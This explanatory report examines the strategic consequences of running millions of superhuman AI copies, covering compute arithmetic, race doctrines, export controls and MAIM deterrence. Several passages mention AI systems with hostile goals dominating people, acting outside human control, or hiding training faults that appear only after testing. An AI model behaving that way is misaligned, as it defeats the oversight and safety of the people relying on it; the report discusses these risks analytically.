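# Rapid deployment of superhuman AI at scale: strategic consequences for governments and firms

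## What it means to run millions of superhuman AI systems at once

Superhuman AI is AI that outperforms the best human experts at most intellectual work. Several companies are trying to build it, and some of their leaders expect to succeed within a few years. Because it would be software, its owner could run millions of copies almost as soon as it existed, and each copy could work faster than a person. Governments and firms might then have only months to adjust to a new workforce the size of a large country's, controlled by whoever held the software and the chips.

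A common starting point is a thought experiment from *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei asks readers to imagine that 50 million people appear somewhere in the world around 2027, each far more capable than any Nobel laureate, statesman or technologist. The reader plays the national security adviser of a major state and must assess the newcomers and respond.

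Amodei's adviser has five worries. The AI systems may have hostile goals of their own and be able to dominate everyone else through weapons, hacking, influence or manufacturing. If they follow instructions, terrorists could use some of them to cause far more destruction than terrorists could alone. A dictator or a rogue company could own all of the systems and use them to take over the world. Even if the systems are peaceful, they could cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth by outdoing everyone else. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) highlighted Amodei's forecast that AI will disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Finally, the flood of new technology could destabilise societies indirectly, in ways that are hard to foresee.

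The 50 million people stand for copies of what Amodei calls "powerful AI", a term with a fairly exact definition. A powerful AI has these properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, among them biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from nothing.
- It has every means of working that a person at a computer has, including text, sound, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet, and it uses them with more skill than the most capable people.
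- It takes on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and carries them out alone, asking for clarification where a good employee would.
- It has no body, but it can operate existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The computing resources that trained it can run millions of copies, each of which absorbs information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, unless the physical world or other software holds it back.
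- The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, perhaps with some groups specially trained for particular jobs.

Amodei summarizes these properties as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The comparison to a country depends on the last two, since the first alone would describe a very good consultant.

Amodei gives inconsistent figures for speed. His definition puts the systems at 10 to 100 times human speed. In the passage about the security adviser, he writes that AI systems operate "hundreds of times" faster than people, then says in the same sentence that the country takes ten cognitive actions for each one of ours. Perhaps the figure drops to ten because the copies have to wait for experiments, machines and humans, but Amodei does not explain it.

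The size of AI's speed advantage over humans matters a great deal. If a government needs 30 days to agree on a response, the other side gets 300 days of thought at ten times human speed, more than eight years at 100 times, and about 25 years at 300 times. Speed also multiplies the amount of thinking that many copies can do together. Fifty million copies at ten times human speed do as much thinking as 500 million people. At 300 times, they do as much as 15 billion people, which is more than the world's population.

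### From one model to millions of copies

A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model's outputs are good, and the developer then holds them fixed for use. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a trillion weights. It is an open-weight model, meaning that Moonshot publishes the file for anyone to download. The weights take up about 500 gigabytes in the compact format assumed in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI and its hardware. A file of that size fits on a portable drive, and anyone who has it and enough chips can run the model.

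An instance is one run of the model, working on its own task. A rack of chips loads the model's weights once and runs hundreds or thousands of instances from them. Only the working memory is separate for each instance, and it stores everything that instance has read and written so far.

Training compute is the computing power used to produce a model's weights, and inference compute is the computing power used to run the finished model. Much the same chips can do both. Models read and write in tokens, which average about three quarters of a word. The chips that train a model can run many copies of it because training must process trillions of tokens in a few months. Producing one token takes roughly two arithmetic operations for each weight in use. Training takes about three times as many per token, because it must also work backwards through the model to find how to correct each weight.

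A developer that trains a model on 30 trillion tokens in 100 days processes about 3.5 million tokens a second. Once training ends, the same chips could run the model at about 10 million tokens a second, counting only the operations required. That is enough for 300,000 instances writing 35 tokens a second each. An estimate quoted in the 2024 essay *Counting AGIs* happens to give the same number of copies for GPT-4, each producing ten words a second. Limits on chip memory lower the true figure. Growth in the chip stock raises it, because a large developer now owns many more chips than one such training run would need. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* puts OpenAI's stock in 2025 at the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s (an older Nvidia chip used as a common unit), with about 44% of it running models and the rest training or experimenting.

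A developer that runs copies of an AI system does not have to recruit workers, train them for years or wait for them to relocate, tasks that take up much of any human organisation's effort. Once it has one excellent AI programmer, it has as many equally good ones as its chips can run. It can put ten million copies on software security one morning and move them all to drug design in the afternoon. Copies do not sleep, so each works 168 hours a week, compared with about 40 for a human employee. Epoch AI notes that if developers also find a way for copies to learn on the job and pool what they learn, the whole population could pick up missing skills much faster than people do.

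Copies of a model share its faults as well as its skills. If a model makes a serious error on one task in a million, ten million copies that each finish 100 tasks a day will make 1,000 such errors daily. A manager of a hundred people would probably not notice the same error rate. People can also catch a colleague's mistakes because they tend to make different ones, but a second copy of the same model is likely to miss what the first one missed. A trick that fools one copy will probably fool them all. Amodei warns that a fault acquired in training may stay hidden in tests and small-scale use and appear only later, so good behaviour in a trial does not rule one out.

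### The arithmetic of copies and speed

How many copies a stock of chips can run depends on two numbers:

instances = total tokens per second ÷ tokens per second per instance

For example, chips that produce 1 billion tokens a second can run 10 million instances at 100 tokens a second each. If a person thinks at ten tokens a second, each instance thinks ten times as fast, and together the instances match 100 million people thinking without a break. Since people work about eight hours a day, it would take some 300 million employees to do as much.

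The owner can also run each instance at 1,000 tokens a second, if the chips allow it. Then there are only 1 million instances, each 100 times as fast as a person, and the total is still 100 million people's worth of thought. The better split depends on the work. Searching a million programs for security holes is easy to divide among many slower copies. Planning a campaign or proving a theorem involves steps that depend on earlier ones, so fewer, faster copies do better. An ordinary employer can get the first kind of help by hiring more people, but can't hire a person who thinks 100 times faster.

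Operators can run fewer copies of a model to make each one faster, but only up to a point. To write one token, a chip must read the model's weights from memory, which takes as long for one copy as for a thousand. Operators therefore run copies in batches, so that one pass through the weights gives every copy its next token. In an idealised version of its calculation for Kimi K2.6, handling short requests on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, Epoch AI found that about 870 copies keep the rack fully busy. Together they produce some 670,000 tokens a second, or about 770 each. With 8,000 copies, the total is the same, but each copy slows to about 83 tokens a second. Between those two batch sizes, doubling the number of copies halves the speed of each. With 100 copies, however, each speeds up only to about 1,090 tokens a second, because the chips must still wait for memory, and the rack's total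 output falls to about a sixth.

Real racks are slower than this calculation predicts. When Epoch AI compared it with benchmark runs, the best fit had data moving at 30% of its rated speed and a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per step. That delay alone limits a copy to 200 tokens a second. A small helper model can raise the limit by guessing several tokens ahead, which the large model then checks in one pass. This roughly triples output at a given batch size.

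Anthropic already lets customers trade the number of copies they run for speed. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model, has a fast mode that runs at up to 2.5 times the normal speed for twice the price per token. A customer paying for 1,000 ordinary copies could instead run 200 copies at the maximum speed for the same money, but would get half as many tokens.

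### What the chips of 2026 can run

Epoch AI's published figures can now replace the round ones. It uses a human thinking speed of 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which is 8.3 tokens a second. It found that in spring 2026 a single instance of a leading model wrote about 30 to 60 tokens a second, four to seven times human speed.

The total is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's estimate covers all the GB200 and GB300 chips in the world at the end of 2025, about 3.4 million chips with roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. It assumes that they all run Kimi K2.6 at a minimum of 35 tokens a second for each user. The total depends on how much text each copy has to keep in working memory, because the chips must reread that memory for every token, and copies can't share this work. The first two columns below come from Epoch AI, and the last two are calculated by division.

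| Text each copy reads before writing 1,000 tokens | Output tokens per second, all chips | Copies at 35 tokens per second | Chips needed for 50 million copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million | 300,000 |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 170 million | 1 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 14 million | 12 million |

The same chips can therefore run more copies than the European Union has people, or fewer than the Netherlands has. An average request from a coding agent falls near the middle row, while long coding sessions can reach several hundred thousand tokens. A copy that spends a week on a research problem would presumably fall in the bottom row or below it. Even in the bottom row, 14 million copies running at about four times human speed would do as much thinking as 60 million people working without a break, which is close to the number in Amodei's story.

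The best models of 2026 are more capable than Kimi K2.6 and most are probably larger, so the same hardware could run fewer copies of them. But Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold a year. At that rate, the range would be 1.7 billion to 68 billion tokens a second by the end of 2026.

Of Amodei's three speeds, only the slowest is realistic on the hardware now in use. Running fifty million copies at ten times human speed takes about 4 billion tokens a second, which the world's newest chips could supply if the tasks were not too long. Running them at 100 times human speed takes 42 billion, which would use most of the chip stock even on short tasks, and 300 times takes 125 billion, which is out of reach. The speed of each copy is also limited. With the 5-millisecond delay and the helper model, a copy can generate at most about 600 tokens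 a second, about 70 times human speed.

No single owner has all these chips, however. The best published figure for one company comes from Epoch AI's study of OpenAI, which combined reports of the company's hardware with its message counts and estimated 19 trillion tokens a day for GPT-5, or about 220 million a second. At 240,000 tokens per human working day, that equals 80 million "digital workers". But a model may need more tokens than a person to do the same work. On software tasks that take people an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens, and at that rate the same output equals only 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Epoch AI's combined estimate is 7 million, with a 90% range from 400,000 to 300 million, which is too wide to justify building a plan on the central number. Epoch AI also stresses that 7 million digital workers cannot fill 7 million jobs, since the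 count covers only tasks the model can do.

The exchange rate between tokens and human work also affects speed. If a model writes 35 tokens a second, one after another, work that takes a person an hour takes the model 48 minutes at 100,000 tokens and eight hours at a million. Some of those tokens are probably text that the model reads, which is much faster than writing. Still, a model's speed advantage depends on how many tokens it needs as well as how fast it writes them, and a model that needs many can lose most of that advantage.

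Developers are already running copies of their models at roughly this scale. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports that Google's models were handling nearly 32 billion tokens a minute through its developer interface in October 2026, up 40% in three months. That is about 530 million tokens a second, which amounts to about 1.7 million copies writing around the clock if the models read eight tokens for each one they write. Those copies are doing customers' work, though, and Epoch AI finds that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, much faster than supply. A company that wanted to use millions of copies on one project of its own would have to take many of them away from paying customers.

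### How near the scenario is in December 2026

Current models come closest to Amodei's definition in the number of copies that run and the tools they can use. They run in millions of copies, use a computer much as a person does, and have begun to control machines. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays Anthropic's demonstrations of Fable 5.2 using robots to solve a puzzle cube and unscrew a bottle cap. It also relays a result on a simulated two-armed robot, where the model beat most AI systems built for that purpose. Speed is borderline, since a model that normally writes 40 tokens a second would write 100 in a mode like Anthropic's fast one, which is about 12 times human speed and just inside Amodei's range.

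The models fall short of the definition on intelligence, and by more in some areas than in others. Mowshowitz reports that Fable 5.2 has solved two open problems in theoretical physics, so it is no longer far-fetched to require new results at the edge of science. Franzen reports that it scored 49.1% on a test of whether a software fix is good enough to go into a real project, the best of the models compared. The management scholar Ethan Mollick calls it "jagged AGI", meaning general intelligence with deep gaps.

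Leading AI models still fall short at ordinary office work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that their colleagues at Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as they would a person's. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. A month later Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the successors of both, and none met the standard for an employee. This is most likely because developers train models hardest on tasks where a computer can check the answer. The evaluation nonprofit METR found a similar split in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report fast gains in the skills that matter for AI research. But when METR asked models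 to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The most disputed capability is working alone for days or weeks. Results on METR's tasks suggest that models can handle increasingly long jobs. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections from such benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. For jobs that the AI completes 80% of the time, the projected length was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Both sets of measurements may be sound, since work inside a company, which is what employers care about, is messier than a benchmark task.

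A state with 50 million copies of today's best models would therefore have less than Amodei's "country of geniuses". The models would work tirelessly and excel at tasks a machine can grade, but they would still need people to choose the problems and judge the results. The state would run out of people to do that long before it ran out of copies. Nobody knows how long this will last. In a later essay, Amodei writes that powerful AI is likely if the scaling laws, the regular improvement of models as computing power grows, hold for only another year or two.

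People who take the prospect seriously hold four main views on what to do about it. Some believe that whoever gets there first will have a decisive lead, so their own side must win. Others think no country should have a monopoly. A third group wants governments to slow or stop development. Critics of that group expect change to be gradual and want as many people as possible to have access. These positions depend on four disputed questions: how fast ability and numbers could grow, especially if AI systems take over AI research; who can control where and how the systems run; whether anyone can protect the model weights from theft; and whether people could still make decisions in time.

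## The view that a lead would be decisive and must be won

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that brought the idea of a national race to superhuman AI into the mainstream. Its core argument, in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, is that the first country with "superintelligence", meaning AI much smarter than the smartest people, would completely dominate countries without it. Aschenbrenner believes China has a realistic path to being that country, and concludes that the United States and its allies have to get there first.

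Amodei holds a more cautious version of this view. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he expects powerful AI to become the main source of any nation's military and economic power. He wants democracies to lead partly because the technology could make repression permanent. The US government also treats AI as a contest with China. Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper *2028* describes a strategy that combines export controls on chips with a drive to sell American AI to the rest of the world.

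Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call the strong form of this view the dominance doctrine. Its key term is decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. The argument has five steps:

1. Millions of superhuman researchers would compress years of scientific and military progress into months.
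2. A lead of a few months in AI would therefore become a large gap in power.
3. The leader could make the gap permanent.
4. Some state will get there first, whatever anyone would prefer.
5. It should therefore be a democratic one.

Amadori and colleagues point out that this view also tacitly assumes the winner can control what it has built. People who expect superintelligence to end in human extinction agree with Aschenbrenner about much of the rest, including the speed of AI progress, but they think nobody would control the winning system. Aschenbrenner takes this problem seriously, and he argues for a long lead largely because it would allow time to solve it.

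### How AI could change the balance of power

RAND, an American research organisation, has worked through the ways in which AI could upset national security. Jim Mitre presented them to a Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), which draws on a paper he wrote with Joel Predd:

- **Wonder weapons.** AI might suddenly give one state a decisive weapon. Mitre's example is a cyberattack so effective that the victim cannot strike back by the same means.
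- **Systemic shifts.** AI might change what wins wars, for example by favouring those who search over those who hide, or large numbers of weapons over precise ones.
- **Empowered nonexperts.** AI might teach people without training to make dangerous weapons.
- **Artificial entities.** An AI system might act on the world stage by itself, outside human control.
- **Instability.** The race might start a war, especially if one state misjudges how close another is to winning.

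Only the wonder weapon clearly favours whoever develops it first. On systemic shifts, Mitre points out that in military history, adopting a technology well has mattered more than inventing it. A state with the second-best model could gain the advantage if it reorganised its forces faster. Anthropic accepts a version of this, and warns that China could make up for weaker models by deploying them sooner across its economy and security services.

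### Would a few months be enough?

Aschenbrenner's main historical example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and roughly matched the US-led coalition in troops, tanks and artillery. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies such as guided weapons, sensors and early stealth aircraft, which he says was completely decisive even though none of the technology was magical.

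The lead needed to produce a gap of that size depends on how much AI speeds up military progress. Aschenbrenner expects a century of progress in less than a decade, or a little over ten times the normal pace. At ten times, a two-year lead would be worth 20 years of weapons development, which is about the Gulf War gap. A six-month lead would be worth only five years, and progress would have to run at 40 times the normal pace for it to be worth 20. Amodei goes further, suggesting that a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines of the Second World War. Those armies are some 500 years apart, so the comparison implies a pace of more than 150 times normal and is probably best read as a figure of speech.

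Aschenbrenner argues separately that a lead of only months could be decisive. If AI systems take over AI research, a few months could separate systems at about human level from systems far above it. The better systems might shut down older militaries by hacking alone, before anyone had built a new weapon. This argument therefore depends heavily on software, while the argument for a lead of years can also rest on drones, missile defences and factories.

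There is decent evidence that AI can speed up at least some science by this much. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, considered what an analyst might have forecast ten years earlier. Between 1994 and 2016, accuracy at predicting the hardest protein structures rose from about 14% to 32%. At that rate, it would have matched AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein model, in the 2070s. AI also identified nearly 400,000 new stable materials, compared with about 2,500 a year by older methods.

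Generous and colleagues, who wrote the paper at Los Alamos, the US nuclear weapons laboratory, think the economics of research will change too. Paying six mathematicians to produce one promising idea for breaking a code might cost a million dollars. AI agents can generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars, or about 30 cents each. Each AI idea could therefore be three million times less likely to succeed than the mathematicians' idea and still be equally good value.

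That calculation only works where checking an answer takes little time or money. A computer predicted the new materials, but somebody still has to make them and find a use for them, just as somebody has to test a new torpedo at sea.

**Building weapons takes time.** Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine, which will carry American nuclear missiles, began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. Even a modest change to a warhead typically takes a decade. Generous and colleagues use these figures to show that a defender might be unable to adapt in time, but similar delays would apply to an attacker whose plan requires new hardware. A country that designed a perfect submarine detector in a week would still have to manufacture it, put it in the right oceans and test it enough to rely on it, which would give its rival time to catch up.

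Believers in a decisive lead reply that much military power is becoming software. Anthropic says a state can field a new ability in targeting, drone coordination or finding security holes within weeks. It has some evidence for the last of these. Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and with it the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Aschenbrenner adds that robots would eventually build factories, which would build more robots. This would overcome the manufacturing problem, but he says the resulting economic gap could take up to a decade to become overwhelming, so it doesn't support the claim that a lead of months would be decisive.

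Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome even nuclear deterrence, which might otherwise protect a state with a badly outclassed army because it could still destroy its enemy's cities. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, millions of mouse-sized drones would sabotage missiles on the ground, and interceptors would stop any that were left. He cites Iran's attack on Israel, in which the defenders stopped 99% of 300 missiles.

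But 1% of 300 missiles is three, and if those three had carried nuclear warheads, Israel might have lost three cities. A disarming strike has to work almost perfectly the first time, against forces the attacker has never been able to practise on. Aschenbrenner's answer is thousands of interceptors for every missile, but building them again takes factories and years.

Generous and colleagues are less confident in either direction. They can imagine AI defeating today's nuclear forces, and they doubt that any credible upgrade would protect those forces against weaknesses that AI finds. They propose more varied weapons as a remedy. The United States has developed many that it never deployed, and these do not share the weak points of its present forces. Constant innovation could probably preserve some way of retaliating, but it would risk an arms race. China and Russia could presumably do the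 same. As of November 2025, Generous and colleagues knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine US military superiority, though they warn that a country with one would keep it secret.

On this evidence, a lead of several months looks too short to disarm a large nuclear power. It could still be very useful for spying and sabotage, and countries without nuclear weapons would have much less protection. A lead of several years is harder to judge because nobody knows how well submarines could hide from future sensors.

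### Could the leader stay ahead?

Amadori and colleagues describe the usual argument that a lead would be permanent. Once AI systems do the research that improves AI, the best systems improve fastest, so any gap can only grow. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, from January 2025, Amodei argued more tentatively that a temporary lead might become durable because AI can help make smarter AI.

Self-improvement alone would not make a lead permanent. Suppose two countries have equal numbers of chips, and each improves its AI at a speed that depends only on how good its AI already is. If one starts six months later, it will follow the same path and always be six months behind. The gap in ability will grow while progress is accelerating, but shrink if progress later slows, perhaps because the easy discoveries run out. The leader would therefore have a period of great superiority before the follower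 reaches a similar level. To stay ahead permanently, the leader must use that period to stop its rival, or have some advantage that the rival cannot copy.

Aschenbrenner discusses using or threatening force, as do Amadori and colleagues. Anthropic is more moderate. It expects a continuing contest, and says the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. This disagreement within the camp matters because a lead that has to be defended every year is worth much less than permanent supremacy, and justifies taking fewer risks to get it.

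Chinese developers can threaten any American lead by reading published research, training on the answers of American models (a practice called distillation) or stealing model weights. Proponents of this view reply that Chinese developers can't copy chips in these ways. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, produces only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. By another estimate, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightened its export controls. If both countries had the same model, the United States could then run about 11 copies for each Chinese one.

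That is a better argument for a lasting advantage than self-improvement is, but the advantage may not be decisive. Eleven times as many researchers rarely make discoveries 11 times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work and wait for the same experiments. A rival also needs far fewer copies to plan a retaliatory attack than to run a whole economy.

### How large the American lead is

The published measures of the gap between American and Chinese models are hard to compare. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, cites a performance gap that fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. A gap in test scores is hard to convert into months, because two models can both do well on an old test and be far apart on a harder one. Amodei estimated in January 2025 that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to American models that were seven to ten months older.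 In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that the American lead was "at least several months", and called such estimates uncertain.

The lead does not seem to have grown much, if at all, in the 16 months between those estimates. At ten times the normal pace of progress, a six-month lead would equal five years of weapons development, well short of the technological lead in the Gulf War, Aschenbrenner's historical example. Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. At the same pace, the top of that range would equal 20 years, just enough to match the Gulf War lead.

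Anthropic argues that the American advantage in chips is real, and that the gap is small because Chinese developers have got around it with smuggled chips, foreign data centres and distillation. They might instead be keeping up mostly through their own skill, in which case closing these loopholes would make less difference than Anthropic hopes. Stricter controls would help show which explanation is right, but the loopholes were still open when Anthropic wrote. Anthropic also competes with the developers it wants to restrict, which is a reason to seek evidence from other sources.

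### Would some state get there anyway?

If states could agree to hold back, none of them would need to win, but Aschenbrenner thinks such an agreement is hopeless. When the superpowers limited their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. But if a few months were enough to gain a decisive lead in AI, a state could win by secretly breaking the agreement. The temptation to cheat and the fear of others cheating would wreck it.

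Aschenbrenner's case against treaties depends on a lead of months being decisive. If cheating brought only an advantage that others could later undo, an agreement would be easier to keep. The evidence on factories and nuclear weapons therefore weakens this case as well as his case for racing. Verification would still be difficult. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls a negotiated slowdown an extremely complex form of arms control, which would need agreement from leading developers in several countries.

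*Against Aschenbrenner*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Aschenbrenner neglects the option of a pause and is too pessimistic about cooperation. It considers his story among the most dangerous kinds that states tell about shared threats, because his story puts national security so far above everyone's security. If enough officials believe that a race is inevitable, they will start one. Aschenbrenner could correctly answer that one country's restraint does not bind another, but his forecast of an all-out Chinese effort was partly a guess about how China's leaders would interpret American behaviour.

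The preference for a democracy is easier to defend. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police who would obey them, and many lost power when those people refused. A ruler with robot police and AI surveillance would no longer face that risk. Aschenbrenner says he does not know which values are right, and favours democracies because they can discover and correct their mistakes.

But a democracy with the same AI systems might stop being democratic. Amodei takes this danger more seriously than most people who want to win the race. He proposes a ban on using fully autonomous weapons at home, limits on buying citizens' data in bulk, and a right for people facing government action to use AI as good as the government's. He also doubts that it would be safe to entrust such systems entirely to either governments or companies. These arguments support a democratic lead with strong checks on the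 leader, which is hard to reconcile with a position that no one else could challenge.

### The policies and where they stand

This strategy relies most on US export controls, which restrict sales to China of the best AI chips and the machines that make them. In 2025 Amodei argued that AI smarter than almost all humans would need millions of chips. He thought smugglers might hide a billion dollars' worth, roughly what DeepSeek's reported 50,000 chips had cost, but would struggle to hide ten billion.

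By May 2026 American prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. This was more than Amodei had thought could easily be hidden, although the authorities did find it. Chinese companies can also use restricted chips without smuggling them. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on such chips in Southeast Asia, which American law allows because it covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. The House voted 369 to 22 in January to close this gap, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May. Two other bills that Amodei supports, MATCH and OVERWATCH, were pending in June.

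Critics worry that the controls push China to make its own chips and find more efficient methods. Anthropic replies that Beijing was already spending heavily on chips before the controls began, and that finding better methods takes many experiments, which also require chips. The Huawei figures support the first reply for now. They also count against Aschenbrenner's 2024 suggestion that China could make good enough chips in large numbers within a few years. He had called the quantity an open question, and it seems to have been harder to achieve than the quality.

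**Building data centres quickly** is meant to turn the chip advantage into working AI. Aschenbrenner expected the largest training centre to need 100 gigawatts of electricity. He thought China might win on construction, because it had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. Two years later, Anthropic still counts cheap and abundant energy among China's strengths, but says American companies lead in chips and money. Concentrated computing power is also a target. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, point to Iran's use of drones against data centres and expect rivals to attack electricity and water supplies as well.

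**Alliances** would spread the benefits and isolate everyone else. Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that share chips and chipmaking equipment freely, deny them to adversaries and defend one another. Others could join if they met its standards, which include a ban on AI-powered repression. Once an American victory was certain, Aschenbrenner would offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting limits on dangerous AI. Under the looser American export drive, countries become customers without taking on such duties. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds that Aschenbrenner's forecasts have held up better on computing and energy than on political coalitions, and that export controls have loosened where he expected a stronger security response.

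**A state-run project** is the most radical proposal. In *The Project*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will take charge of advanced AI development by 2027 or 2028. The leading developers would merge more or less voluntarily into a national effort and work with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. He argues that a start-up cannot defend itself against Chinese intelligence, and that no chief executive should personally command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal.

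The idea has some official support. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) notes that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI" (artificial general intelligence). It adds that such a project would not be easy to set up and secure, and claims that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American developer already. If so, merging the developers into one project would put those spies in the same place as all the developers' secrets, unless the government vetted everyone first.

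The leading developers are still separate companies, but the government has shown that it can control them without owning them. In mid-2026 the White House used export controls to shut down two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on a Friday evening. According to Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #173*, the administration was reacting to a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) and felt that Amodei had not taken its concerns seriously. Anthropic sent staff to Washington to negotiate and released newer versions of both models later in the year. The government's control was clumsy and much less orderly than the chain of command Aschenbrenner describes.

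### Whether racing makes everyone less safe

Abiri argues that racing defeats its own purpose. Dropping safety rules to gain speed, a policy he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", is supposed to bring a lasting lead, faster innovation and security, but he considers all three promises false. In his account, the lead doesn't last because rivals catch up within months. Nor does innovation depend on dropping rules, since clear ones often help companies by reducing uncertainty, as environmental standards helped carmakers. Security suffers because dangerous systems have fewer safeguards in every country that takes part, a result he calls "mutually assured deregulation".

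This is a strong objection to officials who treat regulation as helping China, several of whom Abiri quotes. It is weaker against Amodei, who wants both a lead and regulation. He proposes compulsory outside testing of the most capable models and would let the government block those that pose unacceptable risks. Quick copying by rivals also does not settle the question of chips, because rivals cannot download them.

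People who want a lead also claim that it would make development safer, because a country with rivals close behind has no time to stop and investigate a fault. Aschenbrenner imagines needing a six-month delay at the most dangerous point. A country would still be ahead after the delay if it had started with a two-year lead, but not with a two-month one. Anthropic adds that Chinese developers currently take fewer precautions. Only three of the top 13 had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In a US government test that used a common jailbreak, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

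A lead improves safety only if its holder is willing to use it to slow down. Today's lead of several months might just cover Aschenbrenner's six-month delay. A company or government that had gained its lead by treating every month as precious would find it hard to give up half a year because of an ambiguous test result. The AI Daily Brief reported that Amodei has since joined more than 1,100 employees of leading developers in asking Washington to support a deliberate, international slowdown, which suggests that he does not expect a lead to be enough.

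A longer lead could also be more dangerous to hold. If China's leaders believed that the United States was about to gain permanent supremacy, they would have strong reason to sabotage American data centres or go to war while they still could. Aschenbrenner sees this risk and hopes to prevent it by offering China his bargain once the outcome is clear. But by then China would have to trust a promise of non-interference from a country it could no longer resist.

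## The view that no country should be allowed a monopoly

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that no great power would wait for an offer like Aschenbrenner's. Hendrycks directs the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang now runs AI at Meta. They expect a state that sees a rival nearing sole control of superintelligence to sabotage the rival's project before it succeeds. Since every state can foresee this, none should dare to seek sole control. They call the standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War balance in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering an attack.

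MAIM is both a forecast and a recommendation. *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney's review of the debate, separates the two. The forecast is that threats or acts of sabotage will prevent the United States from developing superintelligence alone. The recommendation is that the United States and China should improve their AI slowly and together, each under threat of sabotage by the other.

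Sabotage looks feasible for now. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that the best AI needs billions of dollars' worth of chips, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Most developers have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

### The steps of escalation

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arrange a state's options as a ladder:

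1. Spying on the rival's project, which states do anyway.
2. Covert sabotage that slows the project.
3. Open cyberattacks.
4. Physical attacks on data centres.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The lower steps serve partly as messages. A government whose leading project keeps failing for no clear reason may infer that someone objects to it, and can negotiate before anyone fires a missile. The United States once needed smaller threats for a similar reason. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, recalls Henry Kissinger's 1957 argument that threatening to use strategic nuclear weapons lacked credibility because the risk of Armageddon was so high. Washington later adopted "flexible response", which gave it options short of all-out nuclear war.

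The escalation ladder can keep the peace only if each side knows roughly what would provoke the other. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want governments to announce the steps in advance and hold regular talks about where the limits lie. They also want countries to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people, and to learn to distinguish a data centre used to pursue superintelligence from one that only runs chatbots. Countries would later let inspectors in.

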